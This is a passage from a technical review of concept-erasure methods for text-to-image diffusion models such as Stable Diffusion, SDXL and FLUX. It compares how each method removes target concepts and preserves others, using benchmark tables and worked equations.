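Here $W'$ is the matrix after the refinement, $e_{ij}$ are the text vectors for target $i$, and $e_j^p$ are the retained ones. This is another least-squares problem with an exact solution. The table shows the effect of each part on 100 erased and 100 retained celebrities.

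| Version | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| Refinement only | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| With modules, weighted sum | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| With modules, least-squares fusion | 18.7 | 61.8 |
| With training on later steps as well | 4.3 | 84.6 |

In this test, the weighted sum erased almost all the targets but lowered accuracy on the retained celebrities, although Lu and colleagues describe interference between modules as a threat to erasure. The fusion step recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and training on later denoising steps recovered most of the rest. They note that the choice of denoising steps helps much less when the targets are few or don't share names.

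In another test, training only the value matrices for 50 steps left 38.7% of retained celebrities recognisable, compared with 80.5% for training only the keys. Five steps of value training gave almost the same results as 50 steps of key training. SPEED, by contrast, preserved other concepts better when it edited only values. MACE's loss probably explains the difference. A layer's attention map depends on its queries and keys but not on its values, so value training can reduce attention only indirectly, by changing the image features that later layers use for their queries. This is likely to affect other concepts too.

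### The residual attention gate

MACE's final matrix is linear, so it protects mostly the kinds of concept on its retained list. Lee and colleagues, whose two theorems concern this weakness, add a gate inside the cross-attention layers. In their method, Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE), each target has its own module. If the columns of $E$ are the prompt's text vectors, the module adds

$$R(E)=BD\,(EA)\,\mathrm{diag}(g),\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\Big(\tfrac{(U_1E)^\top(U_2E)}{\sqrt m}\Big),\qquad g=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(v^\top EA\big)$$

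to the keys or values. The matrix $A$ first mixes the $m$ text vectors, so that each position gets information from the whole prompt. The vector $v$ then gives each position its own gate value in $g$. All layers share $U_1$, $U_2$ and $v$, because whether a prompt names the target doesn't depend on the layer. With several targets, CPE applies only the module with the highest gate value at each position, so the modules don't add up as SPM's do.

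Training moves the target's keys and values to those of a replacement, such as "a person", and penalises the size of $R(E)$ for a set of retained prompts. It also repeatedly searches for small changes to the text vectors that would bring the target back, and trains the module to resist them.

Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested three groups of other concepts. The last two columns give CLIP scores.

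| Method | Erased celebrities (%) | 100 other celebrities (%) | 100 styles | 64 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.4 | 90.9 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| ESD-x | 7.3 | 10.4 | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| ESD-u | 21.2 | 28.2 | 25.4 | 24.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 34.4 | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| MACE | 3.3 | 84.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| CPE | 0.4 | 88.3 | 29.0 | 29.3 |

CPE preserved all three groups almost completely. It did the same after erasing 100 styles, when celebrities remained recognisable in 89.8% of images, compared with 10.8% for MACE. Results for a different kind of concept from the one erased are stronger evidence than results for other celebrities, because some of the celebrities tested were also on the retained lists. For example, the retained list for Hugh Jackman's module included Keanu Reeves and Ben Affleck.

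The gate and the retention term protected different concepts:

| Version of CPE | Erased celebrities (%) | Other celebrities (%) | CLIP score, styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 9.8 | 84.0 | 25.6 |
| Without the retention term | 0.1 | 72.5 | 28.1 |
| Full method | 0.4 | 88.3 | 29.0 |

Removing the gate harmed styles most, while removing the retention term did the most harm to other celebrities, presumably because the gate was then trained without examples that distinguish one famous person from another. Recognition of other celebrities was 81.6% when the retained text consisted only of COCO captions, compared with 87.8% when it consisted only of similar celebrities.

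Protecting other concepts too strongly also stops the gate from opening for the target. When Lee and colleagues raised the weight of the retention term a hundredfold, other celebrities reached 90.3%, but the erased ones were recognisable again in 34.7% of images.

### Bill Clinton and Bill Murray

Suppose a developer wants to erase Bill Clinton and keep Bill Murray. The ideal gate value is 1 for every prompt about Clinton and 0 for every other prompt. The token score in SPM's formula differs from these ideal values if each name is a single token in CLIP's vocabulary.

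| Prompt | Ideal gate value | SPM's token score |
|---|---|---|
| "a portrait of Bill Clinton" | 1 | 1 |
| "a portrait of Bill Murray" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "a portrait of Hillary Clinton" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "a bill on a restaurant table" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "the 42nd US president" | 1 | 0 |

SPM sets the gate to the larger of the token score and the CLIP similarity, so Murray's gate value is at least 0.5. The effect on his image also depends on how strongly the adapter responds to his name. If the response $d\cdot x$ is 1 for Clinton and 0.6 for Murray, an adapter without a gate would give Murray 60% of Clinton's correction. A gate value of 0.5 reduces this to 30%, which might still change his face. For "the 42nd US president", the gate depends entirely on the CLIP similarity. If the similarity were 0.4, the adapter would apply only 40% of its correction, and the model might still draw Clinton.

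CPE sets a gate value for each token. The token "Bill" has the same vector in "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray", so a gate that used only that vector would give it the same value in both names. CPE therefore mixes in the surname before computing the gate. Suppose the mixture at "Bill" is half first name and half surname, and that $v$ has an inner product of 0 with "Bill", 12 with "Clinton" and −12 with "Murray". The gate value at "Bill" is then $\mathrm{sigmoid}(6)=0.998$ for Clinton and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-6)=0.002$ for Murray.

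If the gate opened for Murray by mistake, CPE would move his keys and values towards those of "a person", and his portrait could show a stranger. If it stayed shut for Clinton, the model would draw him as before. Lee and colleagues tested both men, Clinton as a target and Murray among the other celebrities, but report only group averages. MACE has no gate and relies on its weights to distinguish the two. In Lu and colleagues' example images, MACE erased Clinton and kept Murray.

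Attackers can look for prompts that don't activate the gate. When CPE erased nudity without adversarial training, an automated attack succeeded 82% of the time with the gate and 80% without it. Adversarial training reduced these rates to 30% with the gate and 53% without it.

### Sparse-autoencoder edits

A gate controls when to intervene, and sparse autoencoders can be used to choose what to remove. These networks express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and many of these features correspond to something recognisable in an image.

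Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, use such features to train one part of the denoiser. They compare prompts with and without the target and score how much more active each feature is when the target is present. Features that score at least a fifth of the highest score $s_{\max}$ count as part of the concept. If feature $j$ has activation $z_j$ and score $s_j$, its new activation is

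$$z_j'=a\,\frac{s_j}{s_{\max}}\,z_j ,$$

where $a$ is negative, between −5 and −9 in their experiments. The edit therefore reverses these features instead of merely switching them off. The autoencoder turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the researchers train the block with the highest-scoring feature to produce them. A second loss term keeps the block's output the same for prompts without the target. The finished model no longer needs the autoencoder.

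Separate runs erased nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The table gives the average share of images without the target concept and the average FID for unrelated content. SAeUron applies its autoencoder during generation.

| Method | Target absent, SDXL (%) | FID, SDXL | Target absent, SD 1.4 (%) | FID, SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.6 | 81.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 |
| UCE | 45.0 | 96.7 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
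| SAEUron | 42.1 | 47.4 | 97.4 | 266.8 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 89.2 | 43.4 | 95.4 | 82.3 |

In SDXL, the method erased the most and changed other content the least. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it erased almost as much as SAEUron with far less damage. UCE changed unrelated images less but also erased less. In SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, the method's average FID with one-step generation was slightly higher than SAEUron's (29.8 compared with 27.9), but the target was absent from 80% of its images, compared with 44% of SAEUron's.

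Xiahou and colleagues also compared the active features before and after each edit. They scored the edits from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the features changed for the target and stayed stable for other prompts. Their method averaged 0.90 and ESD averaged 0.76. They acknowledge that this measure may favour methods that use autoencoders.

Some concepts are harder to isolate than others. Suppressing one feature removed nudity, but removing churches required changing several. When the researchers erased churches and parachutes one after the other in the same block, the share of images without a church fell from 80% to 64%, and the FID for other objects rose from about 50 to 67. They did not test close neighbours such as monasteries, which may share features with churches.

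On some prompts, the nudity edit removed the whole person. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this partly to strong suppression and partly to the lack of a replacement such as "clothed". People still appeared normally in images from other prompts, and weaker suppression reduced the problem.

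## Comparing the locations on the same tests and in newer models

Erasure methods usually differ in the part of the model they change, the training objective, the retained concepts and the strength of the edit, all at once. Applying the same objective in two places helps to isolate the effect of location. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison while developing AdvUnlearn. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training either the U-Net or the text encoder, then measured FID on 10,000 COCO captions.

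| Training objective | FID, U-Net trained | FID, text encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 16.70 | 16.70 |
| ESD | 18.18 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.88 | 19.34 |

Training the U-Net with ESD's loss hardly affected ordinary images, but training the text encoder with the same loss badly damaged them. This difference disappeared with AdvUnlearn's loss, so the objective mattered as much as the location.

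AdvUnlearn adds a retention term to ESD and trains against prompts altered to bring the target concept back. In the U-Net, training against altered prompts without the retention term raised the FID to 26.48, and adding the term lowered it to 19.88. The retention term probably also reduced the damage from training the text encoder, since training against altered prompts tends to increase that damage.

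The retained set contains only 243 prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an object, and each training step samples five of them. So few prompts may protect so many images because all prompts share the same start token vector. A change to the encoder's weights can disturb every image through this vector, and any retained prompt discourages such a change.

FID does not capture some of the remaining damage. The CLIP score was 0.311 for the original model, 0.302 after ESD edited the U-Net and 0.290 after AdvUnlearn edited the text encoder. AdvUnlearn's images looked almost as realistic as ESD's but matched their captions less well. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, AdvUnlearn also damaged artists with similar styles more than ESD did.

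AdvUnlearn resisted hostile prompts better when it trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net. These prompts succeeded 21% of the time after training in the text encoder, compared with 65% after training in the U-Net. Training more of the encoder's layers improved resistance to prompts for nudity but made ordinary images slightly worse. For objects and styles, Zhang and colleagues found that training only the first layer was enough.

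### Styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas

*UnlearnCanvas* (2024) is a benchmark with images of 20 kinds of object in 60 styles. Researchers fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images, erase one style or object, and use a classifier to check what the model can still draw. Within-domain retention measures how well the model draws other styles after a style is erased, or other objects after an object is erased. Cross-domain retention measures how well it draws objects after a style is erased, or styles after an object is erased.

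Lee and colleagues, who developed HiRM, compared it with eleven other methods on this benchmark. The table shows some of their results, in percent. SalUn fine-tunes the weights that most affect the target, and EDiff fine-tunes the denoiser with separate goals for forgetting and retention.

| Method | Part changed | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
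|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | Text encoder | 96 | 94 | 97 | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| HiRM, random vectors | Text encoder | 96 | 89 | 98 | 93 | 98 | 93 |
| HiRM, chosen replacement | Text encoder | 96 | 93 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| RECE | Keys and values | 78 | 98 | 98 | 84 | 98 | 98 |
| MACE | Adapters merged into keys and values | 55 | 90 | 99 | 68 | 99 | 97 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 99 | 81 | 94 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
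| SalUn | Denoiser | 86 | 90 | 95 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| EDiff | Denoiser | 92 | 74 | 99 | 87 | 94 | 48 |

The text-encoder methods erased target concepts strongly and preserved other concepts well in both domains. MACE and RECE also preserved other concepts well, but they erased less, so they may have done better than ESD on preservation partly because their edits were weaker.

After erasing a style, all these methods preserved objects better than other styles, as one would expect if damage falls mostly on close neighbours. After erasing an object, most of them preserved other objects slightly better than styles, and with EDiff the gap was 46 points. The choice of concepts may explain this. The 20 objects are mostly dissimilar, such as bears, sandwiches and waterfalls, while the styles include close pairs such as "Sketch" and "Pencil Drawing". Style recognition also depends on texture across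 the whole picture, so it may be more sensitive to a general loss of quality. High retention of "other objects" here is weak evidence that a model that has lost one breed of dog can still draw another.

UCE removed 98% of styles and 94% of objects, but accuracy fell to 60% for other styles and 39% for other objects. RECE starts with UCE's edit and adds more, so it should do at least as much damage, yet its accuracy was 98% for both other styles and other objects. Lee and colleagues ran RECE themselves but took UCE's figures from the original benchmark, so different settings probably account for much of the gap. They also took the figures for ESD, SalUn and EDiff from the benchmark, but ran Diff-QuickFix and MACE themselves.

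The methods also differ in their retained sets and replacements. UCE and EDiff use retained concepts, but HiRM does not. HiRM mapped styles to the replacement "An image in photo style" and objects to "Elephant", which is not one of the benchmark's 20 objects. The table therefore compares complete methods and can't show that the text encoder is the best location for every objective.

HiRM also did well in a second test, which erased ten Imagenette objects and three artists' styles one at a time. Accuracy on the other twelve concepts was 81% with HiRM, 75% with UCE, 72% with RECE and 53% with STEREO. ESD-x and ESD-u, which share an objective, scored 71% and 70%, so the choice between cross-attention and the rest of the U-Net made little difference here. Lee and colleagues took these figures for every method except HiRM from an earlier study.

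HiRM preserved other styles less well when it erased several styles at once. Lee and colleagues trained a separate adapter in the text encoder for each of six styles and averaged the adapters. The combined edit removed the targets from 88% of images and kept 99% of objects, but only 66% of other styles.

On SEE, by contrast, AdvUnlearn (in the text encoder), ESD (in the denoiser) and SPM (in adapters) all kept between 53% and 55% of concepts. The text encoder's advantage on UnlearnCanvas evidently depends on the method, the prompts or both.

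### SDXL's two encoders

SDXL uses two CLIP encoders and joins their vectors for each token end to end. If these vectors are $c_i^{(1)}$ and $c_i^{(2)}$, the token's key is

$$k_i=W_k^{(1)}c_i^{(1)}+W_k^{(2)}c_i^{(2)} ,$$

and its value has the same form. Editing one encoder changes only one term, so the other can still supply the target concept. This fits Basu and colleagues' failure to find a single causal site in SDXL's text encoders. SDXL also feeds a summary vector of the prompt into the denoiser outside cross-attention, and an edit to the key and value matrices leaves this route open.

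In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested methods that act at different locations in SDXL by erasing all ten Imagenette objects at once. Their own method, AVCE, edits both cross-attention and self-attention. The last two columns of the table show results for ordinary COCO captions.

| Method | Part changed | Erased objects recognised (%) | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
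| Unedited | – | 87.2 | 31.62 | 11.92 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 69.3 | 30.42 | 15.39 |
| UCE | Keys and values | 0.0 | 22.34 | 37.42 |
| RECE | Keys and values | 0.0 | 22.17 | 35.68 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 77.8 | 31.45 | 13.87 |
| SPM | Adapters | 68.4 | 31.53 | 14.14 |
| MACE | Adapters merged into keys and values | 64.3 | 31.26 | 14.53 |
| AVCE | Cross-attention and self-attention | 8.2 | 30.58 | 14.87 |

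ESD had the best FID of the edited models partly because it erased so little. UCE and RECE had perfect erasure scores only because the model collapsed. The locations can't be ranked by locality from these results because the degree of successful erasure differed at each one.

The methods also erased single artistic styles weakly. The average CLIP score for the erased styles fell from 31.5 to 30.8 with ESD, 29.9 with UCE and 29.4 with AdvUnlearn. *Empty SPACE* had also found that dense edits erased styles poorly in SDXL. AVCE lowered the average for erased styles to 24.4, and its CLIP score on ordinary captions was about the same as AdvUnlearn's.

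AVCE's self-attention edit reaches concepts by a different route from a text edit. It averages the image features where the prompt makes the target appear, which gives a vector $v$. For one target, with $v$ scaled to length 1 for simplicity, it changes a key or value matrix to

$$W'=W(I+\kappa vv^\top)^{-1},\qquad W'x=Wx-\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}(v\cdot x)\,Wv ,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength. Any image feature $x$ that overlaps with $v$ also changes, whatever words the prompt contains. Closely related objects may therefore lose shared visual features even if their text vectors are far apart. Deng and colleagues add retained prompts to limit the damage.

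They also bypassed the text to test whether the denoiser could still reconstruct the target. AVCE did much better on this test than the other methods. Text-side erasure can thus leave much of the denoiser's knowledge of a concept intact.

### Moving an edited encoder

When a developer installs an edited text encoder in another model, the edit's side effects can transfer too. If the edit shifts a word's text vector by $\delta$, each cross-attention layer in the new model receives the shifted vector, which changes the word's key by $W_k\delta$. Neighbouring concepts whose vectors moved during the erasure also keep those shifts in the new model.

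Zhang and colleagues took an encoder that AdvUnlearn had trained in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and installed it in three other models without further training. Two of them, DreamShaper and Protogen, are customised image models.

| Model | FID, original encoder | FID, edited encoder | CLIP score, original | CLIP score, edited | Hostile prompts succeeding, original (%) | Hostile prompts succeeding, edited (%) |
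|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16.70 | 19.34 | 0.311 | 0.290 | 100 | 21 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.86 | 19.27 | 0.311 | 0.289 | 96 | 16 |
| DreamShaper | 23.01 | 27.40 | 0.312 | 0.295 | 90 | 61 |
| Protogen | 20.63 | 24.47 | 0.314 | 0.298 | 83 | 43 |

The erasure transferred well to Stable Diffusion 1.5 but much less well to the customised models, while the side effects transferred to all three. In DreamShaper, FID rose by 4.4 points, compared with 2.6 in the original model, and the protection against hostile prompts was much weaker. An edit that balances erasure and side effects acceptably in one model may not do so in another.

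Lee and colleagues combined edited encoders with a U-Net that had a LoRA adapter for making images more attractive. In their examples, HiRM's edited encoder removed a dog and preserved a cat. MACE's edited U-Net lost the cat as well, and UCE's edited U-Net kept the cat but changed its pose. These examples suggest that an encoder edit can combine well with changes to the denoiser, but they don't show how often it does.

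### How text enters Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes two routes for text in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. A linear layer carries the sequence of text vectors into the transformer. A small network also processes a summary vector, and the model combines the result with information about the current denoising step to adjust features throughout the transformer. In simplified form, the adjustment is

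$$h_p'=(1+s)\odot h_p+b ,$$

where $h_p$ is the feature vector at position $p$, and $s$ and $b$ depend on the summary and the denoising step. Since $s$ and $b$ are the same at every position, an edit to the summary can affect the whole image. In FLUX, T5 supplies the sequence and CLIP supplies only the summary. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses both T5 and CLIP vectors in its sequence.

Joint attention also changes the text vectors as they pass through the transformer. If $c^{(l)}$ and $h^{(l)}$ are the text vectors and image features at layer $l$, then

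$$c_i^{(l+1)}=c_i^{(l)}+F_i\big(c^{(l)},h^{(l)}\big).$$

The function $F_i$ is the layer's update to token $i$. A word's vector now depends on the other words, the developing image and the denoising step. An edit in an early layer can change the text vectors in every later layer, including those of words the edit did not target. Developers can still edit individual projection matrices with closed-form solutions that assume fixed text vectors, but those solutions no longer account for the edit's whole effect.

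Applying HiRM to FLUX shows the effect of these extra routes. Lee and colleagues replaced only FLUX's CLIP encoder with one that HiRM had edited to erase nudity. On a standard set of risky prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 4.5% to 3.2%, compared with a drop from 17.8% to 1.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.4. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score stayed at 0.308 in FLUX but fell from 0.315 to 0.304 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both the erasure and the measured side effects were smaller in FLUX, which makes sense if T5 still supplies most of the prompt's meaning.

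HiRM erased about as much nudity in FLUX as UCE did (3.3% remaining), but less than ESD (2.9%) or EraseAnything (2.6%), a method for models of this type. Diff-QuickFix's edited encoder left 4.4% and slightly lowered the CLIP score to 0.306. The paper's numerical tests of preservation in FLUX used only ordinary captions.

### Preserved concepts in frontier models

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* tests styles and objects directly in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity. Infinity is an autoregressive model that predicts an image piece by piece, from coarse to fine. Its transformer receives fixed vectors from a T5 encoder through cross-attention, so its text conditioning is closer to Stable Diffusion 1's than to FLUX's.

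The paper's method, BLOCK, replaces the layer that carries text vectors into the image model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, it also replaces the network that processes the summary. The replacement, called a transcoder, learns to reproduce the original layer with a large set of features, of which only 32 are active for each input. If $A$ is the set of active features, its output is

$$y=b+\sum_{i\in A}z_iw_i ,$$

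where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its output vector and $b$ is a constant. To erase a target, BLOCK changes the output vectors of the target's active features so that the target's output becomes that of an empty token.

The same formula shows how the edit spreads. If BLOCK changes $w_i$ to $w_i'$ for the target's features $A_t$, the output for a neighbour with features $A_n$ changes by

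$$\sum_{i\in A_n\cap A_t}z_i(w_i'-w_i).$$

A neighbouring concept that shares none of the target's active features keeps exactly the same output from this layer. If it shares eight of its 32 features, the edit changes only those eight contributions. BLOCK does not exclude features that other concepts also use, so locality depends on how well the transcoder separates concepts.

The next table shows the results of erasing objects as percentages. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, judged whether each image showed the requested object or style.

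| Model | Method | Target object absent | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Unedited | – | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| | UCE | 84.5 | 82.2 | 60.9 |
| | BLOCK | 68.0 | 93.0 | 67.5 |
| FLUX | Unedited | – | 95.3 | 31.8 |
| | UCE | 87.5 | 82.3 | 36.4 |
| | BLOCK | 93.2 | 96.6 | 38.2 |
| Infinity-2B | Unedited | – | 95.6 | 38.8 |
| | UCE | 72.5 | 69.3 | 31.4 |
| | BLOCK | 91.2 | 84.5 | 38.3 |
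| Infinity-8B | Unedited | – | 96.4 | 63.2 |
| | UCE | 75.4 | 69.4 | 56.6 |
| | BLOCK | 90.2 | 95.7 | 61.4 |

BLOCK preserved objects almost completely in three of the four models but lost 11 points in Infinity-2B. UCE lost 12 to 27 points. Some of the difference in Stable Diffusion 3.5 is because UCE erased more than BLOCK there.

Style scores need the unedited model as a baseline. Before any erasure, FLUX drew the requested style recognisably in only 32% of images, so the style was already absent from 68%. After UCE was applied to erase a style, that style was absent from 67% of images, which is no evidence of erasure. BLOCK raised the figure to 89% and kept 36% accuracy on other styles. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the style was absent from about 38% of images in the unedited model, 62% after UCE and 70% after BLOCK. Accuracy on other styles was 62% after UCE and 67% after BLOCK.

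A separate comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes closer to holding edit strength fixed, because the methods removed the target object at fairly similar rates.

| Method | Part changed | Target object absent (%) | Other objects kept (%) | Styles kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCK | Text input layers | 68.0 | 93.0 | 67.5 |
| SAeUron | Internal activations | 64.5 | 90.1 | 62.3 |
| EraseAnything | Denoiser | 65.3 | 88.2 | 64.4 |
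| AdaVD | Values at run time | 61.4 | 86.6 | 60.5 |
| GLoCE | Gated adapters | 61.8 | 84.5 | 59.3 |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | Denoiser | 60.8 | 79.0 | 57.4 |
| ConceptPrune | Denoiser neurons | 57.8 | 72.3 | 48.3 |

EraseAnything and Adaptive Guided Erasure both train the denoiser, but their scores on other objects differ by nine points. The objective and how a method fits the architecture evidently matter even among methods that change the same part of the model. Several of these methods were originally designed for U-Nets, so poor adaptation to a transformer may also have lowered their scores.

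BLOCK had an advantage similar to a retained list, because its main transcoder was trained to separate concepts like those in the test, using prompts that combined the benchmark's 20 objects with ten styles. When the researchers trained it on five styles and tested ten in Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy for styles other than the target was 70% in the familiar group and 51% in the unfamiliar group. The target was absent from 71% of images in the familiar group and 53% in the unfamiliar group. Object accuracy stayed above 90% in both.

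UCE's nudity results in FLUX also differ between papers. In Lee and colleagues' test, UCE reduced the share of images with nudity by about a quarter and left the CLIP score on ordinary captions unchanged. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, UCE cut the number of detected body parts by 71%, from 605 to 173, but FID rose from 21.3 to 30.7. The two papers measure nudity differently, but the larger reduction and side effect suggest that UCE made a stronger edit in the second test. In the same test, BLOCK reduced the count to 153 with an FID of 22.8, and EraseAnything reduced it to 199 with an FID of 21.8.
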